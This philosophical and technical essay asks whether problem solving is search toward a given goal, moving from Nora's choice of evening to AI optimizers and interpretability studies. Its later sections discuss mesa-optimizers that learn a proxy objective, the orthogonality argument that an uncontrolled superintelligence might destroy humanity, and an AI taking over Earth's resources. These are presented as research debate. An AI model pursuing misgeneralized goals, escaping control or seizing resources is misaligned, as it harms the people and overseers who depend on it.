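In his 1979 paper "Internal and External Reasons", the philosopher Bernard Williams argued, much as Hume had, that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with something that already motivates her, such as a desire, a loyalty, a project or an emotional habit. But he thought deliberation included much more than finding means to an end. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, quotes one of his examples: "deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, granted that one wants entertainment."

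Suppose Nora is free on Saturday and wants to be entertained. If she had already chosen a film, a search program could plan her evening. The states would be places and times, the operators would be walks and bus rides, and the goal test would be true if she was in her seat when the film began. But she hasn't chosen anything yet. She has thought of three possible evenings and of three things she might mean by "entertaining":

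| Evening | Makes her laugh | Absorbs her | Gives her good company |
|---|---|---|---|
| a comedy film, alone | yes | no | no |
| a demanding play, alone | no | yes | no |
| cooking with friends | yes | no | yes |

The film and the dinner both pass if Nora tests for laughter, but only the play passes if she tests for absorption. If she gives each "yes" one point, the dinner beats the play by two points to one. If absorption is worth three points, the play wins by three to two. The word "entertaining" doesn't determine how many points each quality is worth. Nora has to work out the test before a program can use it to search for the right evening, and most of her deliberation goes into working it out.

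Nora will know a good evening when she has one, just as a chess player recognises checkmate, so a defender of the search model might say that she has a test but can't put it into words. This is partly true, but the chess player can also apply her test to imagined positions. Nora has to choose on Saturday afternoon, and she can imagine the play in detail, including the tears at the end, and still wonder whether she wants that from the evening.

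### Changing the end while looking for the means

The American philosopher John Dewey thought people go wrong when they treat ends as fixed before they consider means. He preferred to write about "ends-in-view", the results a person foresees and uses to organise what she is doing now. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used a comic story by Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house every time they want more. The story is funny because they value the meal without considering the houses they destroy to get it. Dewey used it to argue that nobody can judge an end properly apart from the means it takes.

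Nora first thinks of going to the play, then learns that a ticket costs £90 and that the last train leaves before the final act. She could look for a cheaper seat and a taxi. Instead she asks herself what attracted her to the play, and realises that she was looking forward to discussing it with someone afterwards. She then thinks of inviting friends to dinner, so working out how to see the play has led her to a different goal.

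An instrumentalist can answer that the ticket and the train are ordinary costs. If the value of a path includes money and inconvenience, the play will score lower once Nora learns the price, and her ends needn't change. This is a good answer to the story about the pigs, which is an objection to ignoring costs rather than to having fixed values. It explains the conversation less well, because Nora wasn't scoring that until the obstacle made her think of it, so the instrumentalist has to say that she wanted it all along without noticing.

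Dewey also held that every end, once reached, becomes a means to something further. An enjoyable evening has effects, such as a good mood on Sunday, but Nora needn't want the evening for those effects. Dewey's argument that ends change as people act doesn't depend on this more doubtful claim.

### What an end consists in

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what is "toward the end", not about ends. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. For this reason, Fehige lists Aristotle among the instrumentalists. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) argued that the Greek phrase covers both means in the usual sense, such as a drug that relieves pain, and the constituents of an end, whose existence counts as achieving the end in whole or in part. On this reading, Aristotle also gave the intellect the task of working out what an end is.

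Nora wants an evening of entertainment. The bus to her friend Tom's flat is a means to that evening, while cooking with friends is part of it. To choose a bus, she needs to know about causes and effects, and a search program can use that knowledge well. But she can't tell from that knowledge whether an evening of cooking would count as the entertainment she wants.

Wiggins still regarded this kind of deliberation as a search. The person is looking for the best specification of a vague want, and can't start looking for means until she has one. If the means then prove too difficult, she may have to specify the want again. A defender of the model can describe this search in the model's own terms. The states are descriptions of an evening, the operators add or change a detail, and the test is whether the description is adequate. But "adequate" here only means that Nora judges it so after thinking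 about it. Wiggins didn't think a formula could replace that judgement, which depends on seeing what matters in a particular situation. He identified a kind of judgement that the model leaves out, but he didn't explain in any detail how people make it.

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai had gone further and reversed Aristotle's remark in *Deliberation is of Ends* (Kolnai, 1962). Even a choice of bus can support the reversal. If two buses are equally fast, cheap and comfortable, Nora has nothing to deliberate about. She hesitates only if they differ, say because one is quick but crowded and the other is slow but follows the river. Then she is weighing her time against comfort and a view, and she cares about all three independently of getting to Tom's.

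Path value can account for this, as it did for the coast road on the route map, but only after Nora decides how many minutes the river is worth to her.

### Making a vague end more specific

Henry Richardson turned the idea of working out a vague end into an exact relation. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, distinguishes specification both from applying a rule and from finding a means. Put simply, one end specifies another if it meets four conditions:

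1. The two are of the same type, so that both are ends, for example, and not an end and a prohibition.
2. Anything that fully satisfies the more specific end also satisfies the vaguer one.
3. The more specific end adds details about what, where, when, how, why or with whom.
4. The details are relevant to the vaguer end.

"An entertaining evening spent cooking with friends" specifies "an entertaining evening". "Taking the number 12 bus" doesn't, because a bus ride by itself doesn't satisfy Nora's end. Neither does "an entertaining evening on an even-numbered date", because the date is irrelevant. "An evening spent cooking with friends" fails the second condition, since the friends might quarrel all night. The specified end therefore has to keep the word "entertaining", along with some of its vagueness. Specification leaves Nora far fewer options to search, but it doesn't give her a test that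 a machine could apply.

Specifying an end also has to be more than adding whatever details Nora likes. Richardson's doctoral thesis, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes that people should use trained perception of the situation to choose the specification that best fits all their other ends. Nora also wants to save money, to see more of Tom, who has been lonely, and to be fresh for a run on Sunday morning. Cooking with friends fits all three ends. The play is expensive, does nothing for Tom and ends late. So she has a reason to choose cooking over the play, although neither saving money nor going for a run would itself make the evening entertaining.

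It is doubtful that reason requires a person's ends to fit together. Hills argues against a similar claim by the philosopher Michael Smith that fully rational people would make their desires as coherent and unified as possible. Someone may like greyhounds for their strength, poodles for their elegance and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse, and reason doesn't require her to like dogs in general. Someone else may have only five dollars and want to give five dollars to each of two charities. Her desires conflict, but she wouldn't be more rational if she stopped caring about one of the charities.

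These examples show that a rational person can have untidy desires. They are a weaker objection to Richardson, because a good fit can be a reason for choosing one specification even if nobody has a duty to have tidy desires. A bigger problem for him is that Nora could also improve the fit by ceasing to care about Tom. Like an architect who drops an awkward requirement, she would need some standard other than fit to decide which ends she may give up.

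Fehige objects that such deliberation discovers ends rather than creating them. He discusses Richardson's story of a politician who plans to help homeless people to impress voters. The politician is appalled when he thinks about homeless people's condition, and he comes to want to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson says the politician has adopted a new final end, whereas Fehige says he has discovered one he already had. Fehige questions whether a person ever wanted the thing itself if he would stop wanting it as soon as he had it clearly in mind.

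This is a fair question about somebody who gives up one end for another, but it is less of a problem for specification. Nora wanted an entertaining evening before she deliberated and still wants one afterwards, so nothing she wanted has turned out to be unwanted. Her want was too vague to determine a choice between the dinner and the play. To show that she discovered her answer, Fehige has to assume that her feelings about each fully imagined evening had settled the matter before she began deliberating.

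### Plans already under way

Most people already have plans, so they don't deliberate from scratch. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) builds a theory of intention on this fact. Nora can want to see a film and also want to have dinner at the same hour, but she can't rationally intend to do both. Once she forms an intention, the question is settled, and she normally doesn't reopen it. Intentions are also usually partial. On Wednesday, Nora decides to cook at Tom's on Saturday and leaves the details for later.

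This decision poses further problems, such as what to cook and how to get there. It also rules out other options, so when someone offers Nora a concert ticket for Saturday night, she doesn't have to compare the concert with the dinner unless the concert is special in some way. Bratman justifies this on the grounds that people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with one another. Suppose there are five kinds of evening, each with four possible menus or programmes and three ways of getting there. Planning everything at once means comparing 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. If Nora first settles on the dinner, she has only 12 left, and Tom can start buying food.

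Defenders of the search model can accept most of Bratman's theory. Means-ends analysis already sets subgoals, and AI researchers have built planning programs based on the theory. But it counts against the view that a problem solver has one goal and everything else is undecided, because much of what Nora searches for on Saturday comes from decisions she made earlier in the week.

Those decisions also raise the question of what authority a goal has once someone has adopted it. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) describes the bootstrapping objection. If intending an end gave a person a reason to take the means, she could create reasons just by deciding. But if Nora decides to gamble away her rent at a casino, her decision doesn't give her a good reason to withdraw the money. Broome (2002), in *Practical reasoning*, avoids this problem by arguing that someone who intends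 an end must, to be consistent, intend whatever means she believes necessary, but that her intention gives her no reason to take them. Nora can become consistent either by withdrawing the money or by giving up her plan to gamble. Bratman thought that plans influence which options a person should consider, rather than adding weight to one of them.

Broome's distinction limits what a search can justify. A program that finds the best route to the casino shows Nora how to carry out her intention efficiently, but the route is best only given that goal. Whether she has any reason to take it depends on whether she has a reason to go.

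### Aiming at a value one does not yet grasp

Agnes Callard describes a more radical case in *Aspiration* (2018). A student takes a music appreciation course because she wants to love classical music. She doesn't love it yet, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. She knows she has a poor idea of what is good about the music, and she is taking the course partly to get a better one. Callard says that such people act on "proleptic" reasons, which draw on what they care about now but point toward a value they have yet to learn.

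In Nora's case, the music might be opera. She expects to be bored on Saturday and would rate the evening 2 out of 10, compared with 7 for the dinner. A defender of path value can count later evenings too. If she learns to love opera and then spends ten evenings there at 9 instead of 7, she gains 20 points and loses 5 on Saturday. She should therefore go to the opera, and the calculation needs no new kind of reason.

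That is a good account of somebody who wants more enjoyable evenings. Suppose a pill would make Nora enjoy television just as much, at 9 points an evening, without a boring Saturday first. By the same calculation, she should take it. If she wants to love opera because she suspects there is something in it worth loving, she will refuse. She also can't yet apply the test "loves opera" reliably, because she might mistake a liking for grand buildings and fine clothes for a love of the music. Newell and Simon's answer to Meno depended on a chess player who already knows what checkmate is, whereas Nora is in the position Meno asked about.

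Nora can borrow somebody else's test. A person who has never seen a rare orchid can search for one using a botanist's description, and Nora can rely on a friend who knows opera to tell her which performances to see and what to listen for. This explains how she can start, but it doesn't make the friend's standard her goal, because if she succeeds she will have her own judgement and may come to think her friend has bad taste.

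Fehige could say that Nora already desires to be an opera lover, since the thought pleases her. But his definition requires that the thought please her when she has it fully in mind. If she could fully imagine what an opera lover hears, she would already have learned much of what she is trying to learn. So his test either can't be applied to Nora as she is now or applies only to a Nora who has already changed.

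### Whether a deeper end stays fixed

Defenders of the search model answer all these cases by saying that the ends people revise are not final. Nora gives up the play for the dinner because both were means to a deeper end, and she goes to the opera for that same end. On this view, the goal test stays the same while deliberation shows her how to pass it, and the philosophers have mistaken a change of means for a change of ends.

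The answer needs evidence of the deeper end that is independent of the choices it is supposed to explain. If an observer infers that end from whatever Nora does, it will fit any behaviour, as a utility function fitted to past behaviour does. Several other candidates are more serious.

The simplest candidate is enjoyment. Researchers can identify it independently by asking people how much they enjoyed an evening. But this account predicts that Nora will take the pill, and that nobody will care about anything they can't experience. Fehige himself gives a counterexample. A dying writer struggles to finish her last book because she wants people to read it after her death, and as soon as she dies someone throws the typescript away. She never feels disappointed, but Fehige thinks she has been harmed, because she wanted readers and not the belief that she would have them.

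Fehige's own candidate is the satisfaction of desires in general. This can explain why a smoker should try to lose her taste for cigarettes. It is much less useful to Nora, because aiming to satisfy her desires is little help in choosing between a play and a dinner when her desire isn't yet specific enough to favor either.

A better candidate is how she would feel about each evening if she imagined it fully, because that can differ from what she does. She might love the idea of the play and still go to dinner out of habit. A researcher could ask her on Thursday to imagine each evening, record her feelings, and see whether they predict her choice on Saturday. For her feelings to reveal an end she already had, they should not depend much on how the researcher words the question or which evening she imagines first.

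In an experiment reported in 2006, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked some students whether they would pay $2 to attend a short poetry reading by Ariely, and others whether they would attend if they received $2. All the students then learned that the reading was free. About a third of the first group wanted to come, but fewer than a tenth of the second. Many of the students apparently had no settled view of whether the reading would be a treat or a chore, and took a hint from the question.

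Fehige can reply, probably correctly, that the students hadn't imagined the reading fully. But people seldom imagine anything as fully as his definition requires, so his theory makes few predictions about what they do. We also don't know whether full imagination would have given both groups the same answer. The defenders' answer works for a toothache, where the deeper end is easy to identify, but for a poetry reading or Nora's evening they are assuming that the end was already there.

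The last candidate is an ultimate end such as living well. Richardson (1992) argues that in Aristotle such an end gives structure to a person's idea of the good and limits her other ends, rather than being a quantity to maximise. Nora may want to live well all her life, but that doesn't give her a goal test, because she has to work out what living well consists in, just as she does with entertainment. Richardson also takes seriously the doubt that ordinary people ever think about an ultimate end, which may be an invention of philosophers. If they don't, it is a poor explanation of how they spend their time.

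### Programs that infer their own problems

Some AI researchers also object to treating the goal as given. Cox (2020) argues in *The Problem with Problems* that the usual definition of a problem omits what is wrong with the starting state and why reaching the goal would fix it. A program that stacks block A on block B in a standard test is given no reason why A should be there. But if block D is the roof of a house, placing it on A keeps out the rain, and a program with this information could detect for itself that a house without D has a problem.

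Cox defines a problem as a situation that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions. A homeowner whose neighbours abandon cars in the street has a problem even if she isn't planning to sell, because she would now get less for the house if she ever did. In his scheme, the program isn't given a goal for a new problem. It starts with the observed state, the expected state, its background knowledge and a record of what it has done so far. From these it has to infer an explanation of what is wrong, a new goal and a plan. Cox and others call this goal reasoning, which includes both forming new goals and changing old ones.

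His example is a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. It starts with orders to clear two areas and a plan of seven steps. On the way to the first area it detects an unexpected mine. It infers that an enemy ship may have laid the mine, notes that the mine lies outside the shipping lane, and gives itself the goal of avoiding it. Later it finds another unexpected mine, this time inside the lane. Friendly ships will pass there, so it adds the goal of clearing this mine and changes its plan.

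The vehicle decides what to do about each mine without being told, which the General Problem Solver couldn't do. But its new goals follow from knowledge its designers gave it, including that mines endanger ships and that ships use the lane. The defenders are right here that the goals serve a deeper end. That end is safe shipping, and anyone can identify it independently by reading the program.

Nora's evening doesn't fit Cox's definition very well. Nothing has reduced her choices, and she is deliberating because she has several attractive ones. If she goes to dinner, she misses the play that night, but every choice rules something out. Cox counts only *significant* risks to an agent's goals or actions as problems, so a program needs some standard of significance to apply his definition. He presents his proposal as a challenge to researchers and says he has not solved the task of recognising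 problems independently.

### Whether intelligence includes judging one's goals

A system that revises its plans very well but never questions the goal they serve might be highly intelligent or might lack part of intelligence, depending on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Heylighen rejects, also depends on this definition. Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which doesn't include judging one's final goals.

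Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" that a well-known argument about the dangers of AI uses the word in two senses. They set out the argument as follows:

1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore a superintelligent AI might pursue a goal that destroys humanity.

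Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on whether one's goals are worth pursuing. They think the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, which only finds means to given goals. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow. If both are about general intelligence, the second is doubtful, and if both are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first.

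A defender of Bostrom can use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. People might be unable to control a system that predicts and plans far better than they do, whether or not it can reflect on its goals. Müller and Cannon accept that an AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do great damage through bad design or misuse. Their argument exposes an ambiguity, but it doesn't show that powerful planning requires reflection on goals.

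The ability to question a goal also doesn't guarantee that anyone will give it up. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips could ask whether to keep that goal, but if it judges by how many paperclips would result, it will normally answer yes. To answer no, it would need another standard, and Müller and Cannon would have to say where that standard comes from. Richardson's account suggests why people are different. Nora has many vague ends, so she can use some to criticise others. A system with a single exact goal has nothing to specify and no other ends for the goal to fit. An intelligent system's ability to judge its goals may therefore depend less on its intelligence than on whether it has one precise goal or many vague ones.

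Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) claims instead that rational people don't have final goals. They take part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art, and try to do well by the standards of the practice. Grietzer's formula is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician advances mathematics by doing good mathematics, which tends to lead to more of it and improves her sense of what good mathematics is. Similarly, if Nora wants her friendship with Tom to last, she will try to be a good friend to him.

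Grietzer calls it artificial to redescribe the mathematician as someone who maximises the total amount of good mathematics and has found that doing mathematics well is the best means. Such totals, Grietzer argues, mean little outside the practice. A maximiser of philosophical excellence who admired Aristotle would have to ask whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greek philosophy, and how much value each extra copy would add. Grietzer thinks these questions have only arbitrary answers, and that a working philosopher never needs to ask them.

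Grietzer's own rule for virtues such as kindness is nevertheless a kind of maximising. The agent adds a score for how kind an action is to a score for how much kindness it will lead to later, and the second score has a lower ceiling than the first. Suppose the ceilings are 10 and 3, and Nora is deciding how to treat Tom:

| Action | Kind now | Kindness later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| listen to him all evening | 9 | 1 | 10 |
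| listen, but leave early to help him move house tomorrow | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| frighten him into being kinder to others | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Nora will give up a little kindness now for more later, but she won't be cruel for any amount of future kindness, because the second score can't rise above 3. A path value can express this rule if it scores how she acts at each step as well as what results. The rule has no final goal state, but it still involves maximising. Its scoring isn't fixed in advance, since Grietzer thinks people improve their understanding of kindness by practising it.

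The limits of a practice are also uncertain. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician would still be doing mathematics when it opened a programming tool, searched for papers or took over the Earth's resources to build computers. He thinks a practice may have natural boundaries that exclude the last of these, but he admits the question is hard and relies on more general virtues, such as honesty and kindness, to restrain conduct that the boundaries don't exclude. A commenter on The Gradient's *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue* accepted the formula as a description of something real but doubted that this form of rationality is natural for AIs. The doubt is reasonable, because Grietzer's examples, including mathematics and friendship, are all practices that people developed.

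## Search and goal finding in AI systems

Asking whether an AI would question its goals assumes that it has goals, and theorists disagree about what it means for a machine to have them. Some judge by the results a system brings about, whatever goes on inside it, while others check whether the system carries out a search internally.

### Counting the better outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, judges by results. His measure needs a list of possible outcomes and the system's preferences among them. If there are N outcomes, and n of them are at least as good as the one the system achieved, its optimization power in bits is

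log₂(N / n).

Each extra bit means the system hit a target half the size. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, only one of the 362,880 ways to assign the digits is right, so solving the puzzle takes about 18.5 bits.

The measure does not depend on how the solver found the solution. Somebody who tries assignments at random for weeks scores the same 18.5 bits as somebody who starts with the most constrained column and finishes in ten minutes. Readers of the post complained that the measure left out the number of attempts. Yudkowsky replied that effort depends on the solver, since one kind of mind may easily solve a problem that another cannot. He therefore kept optimization power separate from intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

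The figure also depends on which outcomes the observer counts. If the solver already knows that E = 9, only 40,320 assignments remain, and finding the right one takes 15.3 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a more general baseline, the outcomes expected if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Suppose a valley consists of 1,024 equal patches and a ball rolls to the lowest one. Counting patches gives 10 bits, but under the do-nothing baseline an agent that only watched gets no credit, because the ball would have rolled there anyway.

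It is harder to know what a mind's preferences are. Any particular string of 30 coin tosses has a chance of 1 in 2³⁰, so a mind that wanted exactly that string and got it would have exerted 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky argues that talk of a mind is justified only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the whole description of what happens. For the coin tosses it doesn't, because stating the preference requires writing out all 30 tosses. By contrast, if the driver on the route map always takes the shortest open road, a few words about what she wants are enough to predict her route, however many roads are closed.

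The measure takes the preferences as given, so it can't be used to judge them. If an architect drops every requirement, n equals N and her optimization power is zero, which seems right. But if she drops one requirement for a good reason, her score depends on whether the observer uses the old or the new requirements, and the formula doesn't specify which.

### Searching on the inside

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer by how it works internally rather than by its results. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself doesn't compare ways of holding water.

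A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a learning algorithm searches for values of these numbers that improve the network's score. Like the bottle cap, the trained network may do no searching itself and only apply fixed rules of thumb, but it may also run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that does so a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because it sits below the algorithm that trained it.

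A mesa-optimizer acquires its objective in training instead of having it written by programmers. Suppose programmers reward an agent for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, an agent with the second objective will skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. In the search model, this means that training didn't determine a single goal test, and the agent acquired one of the tests that fit.

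Hubinger and colleagues accept that even a brick maximises something if the observer may choose the objective "do exactly what this brick does". On their definition, an optimizer's goal has a definite place inside the system, where a researcher could in principle find it without guessing from behaviour. This is a good answer to the triviality objection, but it assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. They admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

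It is also unclear what would count as finding search in a network. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that people can name clear examples of search but have no good definition, and that search algorithms may take many more forms than the familiar ones. A* keeps a list of towns with a score for each, and such a list would be easy to recognise. But Newell and Simon also counted solving an equation without a false start as search, and it is hard to say what trace that would leave.

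### A search that takes any goal

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, thinks that many people doubt that networks search because they imagine search too crudely, as producing whole plans at random and throwing away the bad ones. People planning a grocery trip instead work mostly with constraints that rule out large groups of plans at once. If they have little free time but many shops nearby, they look for a gap in the calendar first and choose the shop later. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, so they look for a gap at the end of the day.

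Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a wide range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Such a search is retargetable, meaning that it also works when given a different goal. For example, a route finder that can plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle can also plan one to Sacramento. It can therefore call itself to plan the trip to Sacramento as one part of the trip to Seattle.

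Wentworth gives two reasons to think that a general search can have good heuristics, even though these are usually specific to a type of problem. First, some methods produce heuristics for almost any problem. In relaxation, for instance, the solver ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer as a guide to the full one. If it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, whose length A* can use as an estimate because it never exceeds the true distance. Second, heuristics tend to depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, looking for a free slot first helps someone with a full calendar plan either a holiday or a meeting.

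He then argues that training will favour this kind of search:

1. Training tends to find compact solutions, because a network that needs fewer of its numbers to produce the right behaviour leaves more of them free to vary, so there are more such networks to find.
2. If the training tasks vary widely, the network has to do well on many different problems.
3. One general method takes less room than a separate solution for each problem.
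4. Solving a problem by way of smaller problems is useful almost everywhere, and it requires a search that accepts new goals.
5. Training on varied tasks will therefore tend to produce a retargetable search.

Finding routes between towns shows why the third step is persuasive. A table of the best route between every ordered pair of 100 towns has 9,900 entries, whereas a program that searches for routes needs only a map of the roads and one search procedure.

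The first step is the weakest. Ivan Vendrov objected in a comment that the usual training methods favour networks with small weights, which is different from favouring short descriptions. He added that if large networks contained compact solutions, researchers should be able to shrink them by a factor of 10 or 100 without much loss, but at the time they managed a factor of about two. He also thought that the fourth step applied only to networks that can run the same computation repeatedly, which the standard design for language models couldn't do in a single pass. Language models now write long chains of reasoning and read them back, so they can repeat a method many times before they answer. Vendrov was still more inclined than before to expect something like A* inside trained networks, because methods such as relaxation work on so many problems.

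Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, found the definition too broad. It would include a formula for the line of best fit, which takes in any set of points and returns the best answer without generating or comparing alternatives. Leon Lang doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since a solver has to see the problem as a set of separate constraints before it can ignore one of them. The grocery shopper, for instance, already knows that frozen food melts and that shops close. A general search of Wentworth's type could save a lot of work once a person or another part of the system has described the problem as separate constraints.

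Wentworth says that general problem solving takes more than search, including gathering information and building models of the world. The search he describes can set subgoals, such as reaching Sacramento, but its first goal comes from outside the search.

### Reaching a target without searching

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without requiring an internal search. It describes such a system as a part of the physical world that tends to move toward a small set of target arrangements from a much larger set of starting points, even when disturbed.

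One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it slightly in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². From a guess of 1, the first step takes it to 1.004. If someone changes the guess to 3 partway through, the next step takes it to 2.916, and it continues down toward 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. A starting guess of zero never moves, and −1 leads to the negative root, so Flint's claim that any starting number will do isn't quite right.

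A team of builders with a blueprint behaves similarly. If somebody removes a wall during the night, the builders put it back in the morning. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing toward its full size. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where all the balls come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because water that gets outside the bottle doesn't tend to go back in.

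Flint's and Hubinger's definitions cover different systems. A tree is an optimizing system under Flint's definition, although it compares no plans. A* compares paths by an explicit score, as Hubinger's definition requires, but a small disturbance can make it return a worse path. On the route map, A* has a score of 5 for B and 7 for G after its second step. If someone then changes the stored cost of reaching B from 3 to 9, B's score rises to 11. A* selects G next, stops, and returns S–A–G at a cost of 7 instead of the best route.

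Flint describes optimizing systems by how many kinds of disturbance they withstand, whether one part optimizes another, and how easily a tiny change gives the system a new target. A robot that moves a vase is separate from the vase, and changing a few cells of its memory can make it move the vase to a different spot. A tree has no separate part that does the optimizing, and changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells. No tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different place. Only the robot has anything like the goal in the search model, a description that someone can replace without changing the rest of the system.

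The account shows that a system can reach a target reliably without representing the target or any states and moves. This counts against the idea that all successful pursuit of a goal is search. It challenges Newell and Simon less directly, because they wanted to explain how people and computers solve problems, not processes such as the growth of a tree. The account's definition also does not easily cover problem solving that takes one step. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation is solving an optimization problem, but it makes no series of guesses that could be disturbed.

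Flint's builders have a blueprint, so their target is known in advance and stays the same. The target of Simon's architect becomes definite only as she and the client work it out. If someone hid her first sketch and she had to start again, she might end up with a different house. To call her an optimizing system, an observer has to choose a broader target, such as "a house that the client accepts".

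### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers can test some of these ideas by examining trained networks. Chess suits this work because the rules determine the best line of play in many positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a network with a separate search through possible games. The study used the network without the search. The network takes one position as input and gives a probability for each legal move, so any looking ahead had to happen inside it.

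They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn must take it, and then checkmates with a rook move to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should already contain information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and this made three kinds of test possible:

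- **Replacing information.** The experimenters ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the numbers for one square into its run on the original puzzle. Copying the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, roughly a fall from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square in each puzzle produced an average reduction of only 0.55, or from 50% to about 37%.
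- **Cutting a connection.** One part of the network often carried information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. Setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. That is like a fall from 50% to 18%.
- **Reading off the move.** A probe, which is a small program trained to read information from a network's internal numbers, identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy. With a network full of random numbers, the same kind of probe managed only 15%.

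A probe alone could pick up information that the network contains but never uses. The other two tests address this, because changing the information changed the network's choice of move. Together, the tests are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. They don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play, and a search in their sense compares several. They also left out easier positions, in which the network may choose a move without looking ahead.

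*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports signs that the same network considers more than one continuation and looks as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Probes become less accurate for more distant moves, and the seventh seems to be near the limit. The importance of future moves also varies a good deal between sets of puzzles, so the network may not handle all puzzles in the same way.

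Even if researchers find search inside a network, they still can't tell from that what it will play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, translated the numbers after each of the network's 15 layers into a choice of move. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some layer but not at the end. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Jenner's tests gave much the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was working. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87.3% of the dropped solutions involved giving up a piece. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers away from safe play, it found the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

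The network also estimates who will win, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles its estimated chance of winning was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. So it was not pursuing some other goal, such as avoiding losses. It had learned a habit of playing safe, which works in most positions but not in these. When this habit conflicts with the network's look-ahead, the habit sometimes determines the move.

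### Plans in other networks

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. A box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out, so a careless move may make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure or model of what moves do.

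Probes could read from the agent's internal numbers which way it would walk and push the boxes, many moves ahead. On levels that offered a shortcut, the experimenters were able to steer the agent's route by changing this internal plan. The process looked like a search that ran forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares at the same time. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to do better when given extra time to compute before moving. This is closer to search in the textbook sense than the chess results are, because the agent builds a plan and improves it.

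Language models can also plan toward a goal on a small scale. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its internal activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So the model fitted the rest of the line to one of these candidate endings. The example doesn't show how much of a model's other work involves this kind of planning.

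In each case, people had defined success before the network planned. The rules of chess define checkmate, Sokoban marks the squares where the boxes must go, and the couplet has to rhyme. The language model chooses "rabbit" as a subgoal, much as Wentworth's route finder chooses Sacramento.

### What people supply

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that people do nearly all the real problem solving in AI. They choose the training data, the network's structure, the task, the measure of progress and the wording of each request. He says the machine only adjusts its numerical parameters. He compares current models to someone searching a dark room for a diamond who can't decide to look for the light switch unless a designer has provided for that.

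Roitblat's list is a useful reminder of how much framing happens before a model starts work, but it conflates training with use. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's numbers during training. When the chess network looks ahead, those numbers stay fixed, and nobody wrote the procedure it follows. Roitblat is right that a correct answer doesn't reveal how a system found it, since a method that works only on one test can produce the same answer as a general one. That is a good reason to examine the inside of networks, as the chess and Sokoban studies do. It also means that failure on a test in early 2025 couldn't show what later models would be unable to do.

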